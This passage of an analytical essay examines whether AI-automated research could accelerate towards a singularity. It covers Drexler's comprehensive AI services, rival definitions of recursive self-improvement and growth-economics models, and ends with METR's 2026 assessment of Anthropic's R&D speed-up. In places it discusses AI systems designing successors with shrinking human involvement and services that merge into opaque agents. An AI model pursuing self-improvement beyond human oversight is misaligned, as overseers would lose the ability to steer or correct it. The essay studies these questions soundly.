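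Avasthi (2026) objected that the amount of science entering the record now depended on how much time moderators had rather than on how much science people were doing. With AI tools, a scientist might go from one question to the next in days instead of months. Avasthi argued that this is still human science, because people choose the questions and judge the results. This describes assisted research well, but even if a scientist can judge their own results quickly, other people also have to judge them before they can safely build on them. Mathematicians can now leave much of that checking to Lean, but most other scientists can't.

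The largest study of AI's effect on scientific output is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature*. They used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41.3 million papers, which according to Physics World dated from 1980 to 2025 and came from six natural sciences, including physics, biology and medicine. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders more than a year earlier. But AI adoption was also associated with scientists studying a 4.6 percent narrower range of topics and engaging 22 percent less with each other.

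The threefold difference doesn't measure how much AI raises a researcher's output, because ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories probably adopt AI sooner and would have published more even without it. The narrowing of research matters more for acceleration. Hao and colleagues found that AI draws scientists towards the areas with the most data. If more scientists work on the same questions, they are more likely to duplicate each other's work, which lowers λ, the exponent on research labour in Jones's equation. Progress would then less than triple even if the number of papers tripled.

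AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect, since it led biologists to study neglected proteins. The two findings are compatible because most AI tools need plenty of data, which makes them most useful where scientists have already done a lot of work. DeepMind used AlphaFold to produce data about proteins that had very little, and then gave it to everyone. Whether AI narrows or broadens research may depend on whether a tool is used where data is already plentiful or to produce data where it is scarce.

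An ideal study would avoid these problems by giving AI to some researchers before others and measuring what they invented. In November 2024, a paper by a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) seemed to come close to this. It described an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study*, the paper reported that teams with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials. It quickly became well known among people who study AI and science.

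In 2025 MIT disowned the paper after an internal review. In a statement included in MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two economists whom the student had thanked in the paper, wrote that they had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The paper had not yet passed review at a journal, but many people had already treated its numbers as some of the best evidence that AI speeds up research. Even if the 44 percent figure had been real, it would have shown only one gain from one tool.

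## Drexler's AI services: automated research without a self-improving agent

AI research produces tools that AI researchers use, whereas faster biology does little to improve AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that this feedback loop could lead to superhuman abilities without any machine redesigning itself. He called the result "comprehensive AI services". A service is a task done for a client, which may be a person or another program. Examples include translating a document and finding a better way to train a translation program.

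### Automating research one task at a time

Drexler's argument is short:

1. Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research that nobody has automated yet are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all of AI research.

The argument depends almost entirely on its first premise, which Drexler assumes without defending. Anyone who doubts that AI will ever choose good research questions can reject it. The conclusion is also about how much of the work machines do, not how fast AI improves. A fully automated laboratory could still run into diminishing returns. Drexler wrote that the pace would have "no obvious limits", which is weaker than saying the growth rate would keep rising.

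Drexler mainly argued against the idea that the loop needs a single agent that rewrites itself. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, building tests and designing chips, and none requires competence at everything. Combining them all in one machine would only make the job harder, because "drawing a conceptual boundary around a system does not simplify its contents". Automated research could produce a self-improving agent, but wouldn't need one. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a January 2019 workshop, says that the C in CAIS serves the same purpose as the G in AGI (artificial general intelligence), since the collection of services is general even if no single service is.

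His later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives an example from before the deep learning boom. To train a neural network, a program has to calculate how changing each of the network's parameters would affect its errors. Researchers used to derive the formulas by hand for each family of networks, which was slow and easy to get wrong. Theano and later software automated this, so many more people could build neural networks. Similarly, researchers used to choose training settings by trying every combination in a grid, and smarter search methods often cut the computation needed about tenfold.

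The essay accepts that removing one bottleneck changes little, but adds that removing all of them would bring a revolution. It says less about the case in between, where one bottleneck remains and limits the pace of everything else.

### One development cycle

Drexler listed the services that a development process would need, but did not follow one project from start to finish. Suppose a company wants a program that designs neural networks that are cheaper to train. With Drexler's services, the work might go like this:

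1. A person describes the goal. A language service interprets the request and asks about anything unclear, such as how much accuracy the company would give up for a lower cost.
2. A design service proposes several versions, with the likely costs and risks of each. A person chooses one.
3. An implementation service builds that version, using components from earlier projects where it can, and trains it.
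4. Testing services measure how well the program works, and separate critic services look for faults. A person judges whether the results are good enough.
5. A monitoring service watches the finished program in use and collects feedback from every copy. Development services use the feedback to build and test an upgrade.

The program doesn't have to learn or change while people use it. It can still help build another service, perhaps a better implementation service, which can then build a better network designer. The collection of services keeps improving, although no service modifies itself.

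People make decisions in steps 1, 2 and 4. Drexler expected their role to shift from technical work to describing tasks and evaluating performance, which is close to the division of labour in assisted research.

### Do the services have to wait for people?

Drexler distinguished participation, which means acting within the research process and possibly delaying it, from guidance, which means setting objectives and assessing results from outside. People could also monitor the process and intervene if something looked dangerous. In basic research, such as work on training algorithms, he considered participation optional and thought that neither guidance nor monitoring had to slow the work. But he expected many applications that affect the world directly to need extensive human involvement.

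Moving people outside the loop removes the delay of waiting for them because they decide less of what happens inside it, and their share shrinks as the machines get faster. As a rough example, suppose a cycle takes ten days of machine work and one day of waiting for a person's decisions. If the machines become 100 times faster, the cycle shrinks from 11 days to 1.1 days, and it can never take less than one. If the machines carry on without waiting, the cycle takes only 0.1 days, but a person who reviews the work once a day now sees the results of ten cycles at once. If the machines become ten times faster again, each daily review covers a hundred cycles.

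Drexler's process starts as assisted research and, if fully automated, ends with many AI systems sharing the work of designing their successors. People might still steer it, but it no longer needs them if the design work would continue with nobody answering questions. Good's premise that a better machine is a better designer applies equally to a collection of services and a single machine. Drexler gives good reasons to think that an intelligence explosion doesn't require a self-improving agent, but he does not show that it could happen without AI doing the designing.

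### Rival definitions of recursive self-improvement

People disagree about whether to call such a process recursive self-improvement. Ord would, since his definition covers any amount of AI help. It also covers an AI editing its own files and an AI building a new system, even if the gains soon taper off.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, uses a narrower meaning. Its *Technical primer*, from November 2026, calls the growing delegation of research work "AI R&D automation" and says that "recursive self-improvement" is a common name for full automation, with no need for human intervention. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI model building better versions of itself without human guidance. Drexler's fully automated loop probably meets the institute's definition, because it needs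 no human intervention to keep running, but it fails Scribner's if people still guide it from outside.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes one AI system that improves its own architecture, training or code, then uses the improved version to make further improvements. On a strict reading of this description, Drexler's services would never count as recursive self-improvement, even if people did none of the work.

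Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that where we draw the boundary around a system helps us understand what it can do. Any improvement loop needs a signal that shows whether a change was an improvement, and something that can change that signal. In the cycle above, the tests and critics provide the signal, and people can change it by revising the goal. If we count only the programs as the "self" that improves, we leave out the people, who are part of what makes the loop work.

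An experiment from July 2026 illustrates the difficulty. In *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, the Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) describes AIDE², from the start-up Weco, in which one AI agent spent eight days rewriting the code of another. The rewritten agent beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years. But the first agent was improving a different agent, and people had set the goal, the tests and the budget. Some of the speed-ups were also false. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 points out that an agent that fixes more bugs has only become better at its job. Recursion requires each round of improvement to make the next more productive, and one successful rewrite doesn't establish that.

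### Bostrom's crossover

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a definition that allows for degrees. He used "crossover" for the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from others' work on it. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, rephrases this as the point where a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs.

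The notes use Google as an example. If Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working time searching, the improvement saves them 0.05 percent of their time, so they make the next improvement only about 0.05 percent faster. If Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts, drove their cars and so on, a 10 percent improvement in all of them might make the employees nearly 10 percent more productive, in which case Google would have reached crossover.

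Bostrom expected growth to speed up after this point. He used a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort spent improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose that people always contribute 1 unit of effort, that the AI contributes as much as its own intelligence, and that recalcitrance stays at 10. The AI's contribution matches people's at the crossover, when its intelligence reaches 1 and is growing by 20 percent a year. By the time its intelligence reaches 10, the growth rate has fallen to 11 percent, and it keeps falling towards 10 percent.

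Crossover by itself doesn't produce continuing acceleration. The growth rate rises only if the AI becomes easier to improve, or if its contribution grows faster than its intelligence. Bostrom thought the AI would probably become easier to improve, but the notes conclude that the overall case for a fast takeoff is not convincing.

Crossover also depends on where we draw the boundary. A single service in Drexler's process may never reach it, because other services and people supply most of what that service needs. All the services together could reach it, and if we include the people too, the system has been past crossover from the start. If we draw the boundary around one company's AI systems, Anthropic's seem to be short of crossover. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) reports, citing a letter by the AI Security Institute, that AI leads 26 percent of the company's research and development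 under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The share of work that AI leads is only a rough guide to the share of improvement it causes. Even after crossover, people could be doing almost half the work and delaying the rest.

### Would the services merge into agents?

Research tasks depend on one another, which is a reason to expect separate services to merge. A failed test may mean that the original goal was wrong, and a system that keeps the whole project in memory can detect this more easily than five systems that exchange reports. The services also need a coordinator, and a program that plans a project for weeks, assigns jobs and reacts to failures is what most people would call an agent. Owners may also want such agents, for instance to make money with little supervision.

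Drexler replies that coordination is just another task that a service can do. Anyone who could build a self-improving agent could already use the same technology to speed up ordinary research, so the agent would add little. He also argued that optimising a program for a limited task makes it more focused, leaving it "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Separate services can also compete and check one another's work, which is harder to arrange inside a single agent.

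For these reasons, people could do without self-improving agents, but they might build them anyway. Drexler conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that someone will probably build the agents unless others actively prevent it. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* mentions the prediction that today's many systems will collapse into one opaque agent, and says that "probably adequate" effort is going into opposing such a collapse. This judgement about people's efforts doesn't show that separate services would win on their merits.

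The research agents of 2026 look less like narrow services than Drexler's 2019 account suggests. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a commentary from February 2026, describes automated research as a workforce that will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands at each leading company, most of it AI. A single language model can interpret a request, propose a design, write the code and criticise the result. Drexler's later essay largely accepts this, and says language models now help with understanding tasks and judging results, which are jobs he expected in 2019 that people would move into.

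Salvaggio points out that today's agents are many copies with the same training, and that a loop needs variety to keep improving. This weakens Drexler's argument about independent checks, because a critic that shares its training with the builder may well miss the same mistakes.

But the agents mostly don't rewrite themselves. They write code and run experiments that lead to a new model, much as Drexler described. Scribner reports that an OpenAI employee said the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments that people direct. According to the AI Security Institute, AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

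A study from the summer of 2026, which Salvaggio describes, may help explain why. AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and human researchers graded the agents' work. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses and using feedback, and they persisted with approaches that had obviously failed. Newer models may do better, but if this weakness lasts, guidance will be a bottleneck task however many agents a company runs.

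### How the definition changes the answer

Whether research can accelerate towards a singularity without AI designing its own successor depends partly on what counts as doing so:

| What counts | When Drexler's services would do it | Can research accelerate without it? |
|---|---|---|
| One system rewrites itself | Never | Yes, if Drexler is right that services can do the same work |
| AI does the design work and no longer needs people | Once automation is complete | Only if the tasks people keep don't hold back the rest |
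| AI does most of the work of improvement | After crossover | Perhaps, while people still do most of it |
| AI does any of the work | From the start | Only through loops without AI, such as population growth |

The top row gives the most encouraging answer, mainly because it excludes so little. It would allow a laboratory with no people in it, as long as several programs shared the work. Every AI company already does something that the bottom row excludes. The second row leaves open how much research can speed up while some of it still has to wait for a person, and evidence could settle that question.

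## Growth models: how much of research people can keep

Economists often model research as a set of tasks, some done by machines and some by people, and ask how much the human tasks hold back the rest. These models depend on a few numbers that nobody has measured well, so the models are unreliable for predicting dates but more useful for working out which numbers matter.

Most of them build on Charles Jones's equation for research with diminishing returns:

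dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

As before, A is technology, L is research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the growth rate that the same number of researchers can produce halves each time technology quadruples.

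β varies widely with the field and with what A measures. The chip industry's record implies a β of about 0.2, if λ is 1. For ideas in the economy as a whole, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a value equivalent to 3, taken from Bloom and colleagues. With a β of 3, research effort must rise eightfold each time A doubles to keep A's growth rate constant.

### Tools that multiply a fixed staff

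Suppose that the number of researchers never changes, but better technology gives them better tools. The tools multiply everyone's work by A^γ, where γ measures how strongly technology raises researcher uplift. Replacing L with L × A^γ gives:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1+λγ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ A^(λγ−β), which rises with A only if λγ is greater than β. This means better tools have to speed up research more than the growing difficulty of the work slows it down.

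The table shows what happens when technology improves 32-fold, with λ at 1 and β at 0.5.

| γ | Work per researcher | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.18 times |
| 0.3 | 2.8 times | half |
| 0.5 | 5.7 times | unchanged |
| 0.7 | 11.3 times | double |
| 1 | 32 times | 5.7 times |

In the second row, the tools nearly triple each researcher's output, but growth still slows to half its old rate. So we can infer little about growth from a large uplift unless we also know how much harder the work has become.

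The last row corresponds to the models that Ord describes, in which more efficient AI means proportionately more researchers. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", because the AI workers become more numerous rather than cleverer. But γ doesn't have to be 1 for the growth rate to keep rising. It also keeps rising at 0.7, and in that case the model still has people doing research.

However, γ may not stay at 0.7. For it to stay there, the tools have to keep multiplying people's work by the same proportion with each doubling of A, which gets harder if there are tasks the tools never help with.

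### When some tasks stay at human speed

Let h be the share of research time that goes into bottleneck tasks, which stay at human speed. If tools make everything else s times as fast, research as a whole becomes 1 / (h + (1−h)/s) times as fast. With h at 10 percent, research always stays less than 10 times as fast, however fast the tools are. It becomes 5.3 times as fast with tools that are 10 times as fast, 9.2 times with tools that are 100 times as fast, and 9.9 times with tools that are 1,000 times as fast.

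The speed-up is limited to 1/h, as in the calculation for Licklider, so a human share of 1 percent would cap it at a factor of 100. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law. It pushes γ in the growth equation towards zero, because once the machines' part takes hardly any time, making them faster barely speeds up the research.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives an example of a task that might stay with people. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. By definition, people still make these decisions in assisted research.

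A capped speed-up can still produce a lot of progress. Suppose technology was growing by 10 percent a year before the tools arrived, and β is 0.5. With a tenfold uplift, technology improves 100-fold before growth falls back to its old rate, and this takes 18 years instead of 180. But if β is 3, growth returns to its old rate once technology has slightly more than doubled.

For the growth rate to keep rising, the human share, h, has to keep shrinking. Once machines are so fast that only the human part takes noticeable time, uplift is 1/h. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, each doubling of technology has to bring 41 percent more uplift just to hold the growth rate steady, so h has to fall by about 29 percent. A human share of 10 percent would have to fall to about 7 percent after one doubling and 5 percent after two, and it would have to fall faster than that for growth to accelerate.

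Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the consequences for growth over time in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They first considered a single burst of automation in research, after which people keep the remaining tasks for good. Technology ends up at a higher level than it otherwise would have, but its long-run growth rate is the same as before. (This assumes that ideas get harder to find and that tasks can't easily replace one another.)

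They then supposed that machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The same researchers work on fewer and fewer tasks, so each task gets more attention, and technology can grow exponentially even if their number doesn't increase. If machines take over 5 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and β is 0.5, growth settles at roughly 10 percent a year.

Even then, growth stays steady while the human share keeps shrinking towards zero. For growth to keep accelerating, machines would have to take over a rising fraction of the remaining human work each year, such as 5 percent, then perhaps 6, then 7. People can still do some of the research throughout.

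### Whether tasks can stand in for one another

The limit of 1/h assumes that every result requires a set amount of human work. In real research, plentiful machine work can often make up for scarce human judgement. A scientist with time for only one of ten possible experiments has to choose carefully, but the choice matters less if machines can run all ten.

Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 when tasks must be combined in fixed proportions and rises as they become easier to swap. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) gives a formula for the maximum speedup when σ is below 1. If machines become infinitely good at everything except the tasks left to humans, which make up a share h of research spending, progress speeds up by a factor of 1/h^(1/(1−σ)).

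| σ | Ceiling if people keep 10% | Ceiling if people keep 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 27 | 720 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 or more | none | none |

The third row combines two effects that multiply each other. Laboratories can move everyone to the tasks that machines can't do, so these tasks get ten times as many people when h is 10 percent. The large amount of machine work contributes another factor of ten.

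Benjamin Jones sets σ at 0.5 in his main examples and assumes that people account for two-thirds of research spending at the start. If machines take over 90 percent of people's research tasks and do them infinitely well, progress becomes at most 225 times as fast. If they take over only a quarter, it becomes at most 4 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, machines have to take over roughly half of the tasks, however productive they are. If they take over 60 percent, they must be 100 times as productive as machines were before to reach that speed-up, but if they take over 80 percent, 10 times is enough. So a machine that does most of the tasks fairly well usually helps more than one that does half of them perfectly.

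His evidence for a σ of about 0.5 comes from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. That was the estimate for the median field, and tasks seemed hard to substitute for one another in every field. However, the study looked at how differences among people affect a team's results, so it is only indirect evidence about people and machines.

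He also gives a simpler argument. Inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute. If tasks could easily substitute for one another, economics research should have sped up enormously, and it didn't. I think this argument is quite persuasive about calculation, but less so about machines that can do many different tasks.

If σ is exactly 1, the human share weakens the loop but no longer imposes a ceiling. If tools speed up the machines' tasks in proportion to A, then γ equals 1−h, and growth accelerates as long as λ(1−h) is greater than β. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, people could keep just under half of all research forever and the growth rate would still rise.

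Aghion and colleagues describe a case like this, in which machines do half the tasks in research and half the tasks in producing goods. In their model, output reaches infinity in finite time if technology raises production strongly enough. The result holds, although Charles Jones later pointed out an error in the published proof and credited the economist Philip Trammell with a correct one.

The three economists don't think σ is above 1, although a value that high would be very convenient for assisted research. If it were above 1, accumulating ordinary equipment would be enough to make growth explode, with no further automation. The world has accumulated equipment for two centuries, and this hasn't happened.

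### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. They call tasks "weak links" because the scarcest ones limit output, and they set σ at 0.3.

To find out when machines took over which tasks, they first had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list 150 essential tasks for each industry and judge, for each year from 1920 to 2020, whether machines were doing each task. Combining the answers with official statistics, they estimated that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, American private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023.

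This is probably the best historical support for the claim that the human share must keep shrinking. But it depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers, and Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". If machines took over tasks at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They then simulated a future in which new ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks, including research, and this leads to more new ideas. If machines keep improving as they have in private business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13 percent higher than with no acceleration. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes become infinite around 2060, unless there is a fixed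 share of essential tasks that only people can do.

If people do keep such a share, say 5 percent, infinitely productive machines doing the other 95 percent would make output about 3.6 times as large. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at their remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

In the slower simulation, growth rises in the same way for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over everything or stop at 97 percent, so nobody could tell during that time which would happen. A few years of rising growth at an AI company would be even weaker evidence about how the process ends.

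The dates deserve little weight. Jones and Tonetti calculate a number for the strength of the feedback, and growth explodes if it is above 1. It is 2.06 for the computer industry and 0.95 for private business, so a small error could mean that growth explodes even in the private business case. Their paper is also a preliminary draft, with a warning that the numbers may change.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that they underestimate how general AI will be, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The dispute is mostly about how soon machines can take over the last few tasks, and records of tractors and spreadsheets provide little evidence about that.

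The economy also includes a lot of work that AI research doesn't need, such as nursing and rewiring houses. Benjamin Jones expects the ceiling to be much higher in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, than in drug development or particle physics.

### Permanently faster growth without an explosion

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, asked what would happen if scientists everywhere worked as AI researchers do. They collected data on 151 image-recognition models from 2012 to 2021 and estimated how much of the progress came from computing and how much from skilled people. Computing contributed a lot, and they calculated that a firm doing this kind of research would be about five times as reliant on equipment as American science and engineering research is now.

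This matters because a growing economy can buy more computers but not a larger population. More computers make each scientist more productive, new ideas make the economy grow faster, and a richer economy buys more computers. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that if deep learning spread through American research, productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as it did on average over the previous 70 years, and would keep growing at that rate.

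This is a model of assisted research, because scientists remain essential throughout, and the result is a one-time speed-up. But the economists ruled out an explosion in advance by assuming that the exponents on research equipment and existing ideas add up to less than 1, which guarantees that growth settles down.

Technology's long-run growth rate depends heavily on the exponent on equipment. With the values from one of their examples, 0.5 for existing ideas and 0.4 for scientists, and population growing by 1 percent a year, an equipment exponent of 0.1 gives a rate of 1.25 percent a year. At 0.2 the rate is 2 percent, at 0.3 it is 3.5 percent, and at 0.4 it is 8 percent. At 0.5 the formula breaks down, because growth no longer settles at any rate. So the model shows what happens if the feedback is too weak for assisted research to explode, and it doesn't rule out an explosion if the feedback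 is stronger.

The word "permanently" also needs qualifying, because long-run growth in the formula is proportional to population growth. If population stops growing, technology's percentage growth rate eventually falls towards zero, however much computing each scientist has. Growth therefore still depends partly on the loop that Kremer traced through history.

### A singularity within six years

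Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a much more dramatic result by connecting several kinds of research. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, as when better chips help people who write AI software. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

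In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

People therefore keep 95 percent of the research on chips and everything else, far more than in most of these models. But they keep none of the software research, which is successor design, so the six-year figure isn't evidence of what assisted research can do.

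The condition implies that each task left to people weakens the software loop, and the other loops have to make up the difference or growth won't explode. Jones's equation gives a rough limit on how much of the work people could keep. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5 for AI software, and σ is 1, the software loop alone could sustain the acceleration only if people kept at most a sixth of the work. Better chips and more money would raise that limit.

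If tasks are harder to substitute for one another, even a one-sixth human share is too much, because any fixed share eventually caps the speed-up. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. This fits the arithmetic above, but it means people's share of the work must keep shrinking.

### Machines that build more machines

Growth might also explode without new ideas if machines could make more of themselves. Suppose machines do every job in the economy, including building machines, and nobody improves the design. Each machine produces enough in a year to pay for half a new one, the owners reinvest everything, and 10 percent of machines wear out each year. The number of machines then grows by 40 percent a year and doubles about every two years.

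That is far faster than any economy has ever grown, but the rate stays at 40 percent because twice as many machines build twice as many new ones. Copying an unchanged design therefore gives only exponential growth.

This agrees with a 2020 review by Trammell and Anton Korinek. As Besiroglu and colleagues summarise it, the review concluded that automating the production of goods can raise the growth rate once, while automating research can raise it without limit. Jones and Tonetti list that review, and a later paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, among the works that point to explosive growth, but they say the explosion comes from automating both goods and ideas, not from copying alone.

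The result changes if the design keeps improving, even if people make all the improvements. Suppose human researchers make machines 2 percent more productive each year. After 35 years, each machine produces enough to build one new machine a year, up from half of one, and the economy grows by about 90 percent a year. Aghion and colleagues show that the growth rate in such an economy rises without bound but never becomes infinite at any finite date.

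So economic growth could keep accelerating without AI designing its successor. Research would not accelerate in this example, since people would still be improving machines by 2 percent a year. The example also requires machines to do every job outside research, and enough land, energy and raw materials for them. It's hard to believe that machines could do all those jobs but not help with research.

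If the copied machines can also do research, the number of researchers grows by 40 percent a year. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, technology's growth rate then settles at an enormous 80 percent a year. It keeps rising only if better technology also speeds up the copying, much as better farming once supported more people.

### Limits that apply even without people

Research would still have bottlenecks without people, because AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. If half of all research time is spent waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten, infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace.

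Extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but each experiment takes as long as before unless the chips are faster or the method is better. This is because a training run consists partly of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

A company also can't try every possible model at once. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions. With today's storage, a machine that held them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

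Better algorithms may reduce the computing power an experiment needs, so this bottleneck could shrink as AI improves. That makes it less rigid than the bottleneck created by a task people refuse to give up.

Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, thinks that growth models have neglected a more general problem. Duplicating a research team, unlike duplicating a factory, doesn't double its output, because both teams make the same discoveries. Jones's λ allows for some duplication, but still implies that with enough researchers, progress can be as fast as you like. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

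How many researchers can usefully work at once depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual models are right. If it improves somewhat more slowly, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves too slowly for that, automating research raises the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

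A new copy of an AI researcher can start with everything the other copies know, an advantage over human researchers that could bring a large one-time gain. But copies tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Nobody has measured how serious this problem is. Trammell proposes giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents to see when extra agents stop helping.

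The last limit is Ord's generation time. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the one before and takes half as long to build, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, but no generation can take less than a month. If the first takes six months, the second takes three months, the third takes six weeks, and every later one takes a month. Capability then doubles 12 times a year, an annual increase of about 4,000-fold, but the growth rate stops rising.

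It could rise further only if each generation brought a larger gain than the last. Ord thinks a period of superexponential growth would most likely end when people or machines can't shorten the loop any more.

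## Anthropic in 2026: how much AI speeds up the people who build it

The growth models' results depend almost entirely on researcher uplift and whether it keeps rising. In the autumn of 2026, an outside group got an unusually close look at both inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic's researchers use Claude to build the next Claude, so some of the time it saves them goes into improving Claude. Engelbart wanted this kind of loop for his laboratory, though his tools were far weaker.

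### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI systems. Its staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published the findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the team as equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use, and training compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train a model.

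The team also saw forecasts for a future model and scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not get the chance. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but it gave METR more access than METR had expected.

According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR runs on donations and takes no payment from AI companies. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

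### About twice the old pace

Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate covers "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and gradable results.

The public part of the case rests on an index called AECI. It is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. If a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on such an index and now gain 19, they are improving 1.9 times as fast. METR's main analysis found that ratio, but other analyses gave different ones:

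| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

The second row is the most worrying, because at 1.1 hardly anything has changed. Much of the spread comes from different assumptions about the relative difficulty of the benchmark questions. A model that goes from 80 to 90 percent on a test has improved a lot if the last questions are extremely hard, and much less if they resemble the others. Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The confidence interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about question difficulty.

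METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, in which case some of the speed-up is just a recovery.

Adding the newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, with the same pace before and after. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

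Benchmarks are also becoming less useful for this purpose because the best models are nearing the maximum score, as happened with FrontierMath. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

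### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say which of its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but could not describe that evidence.

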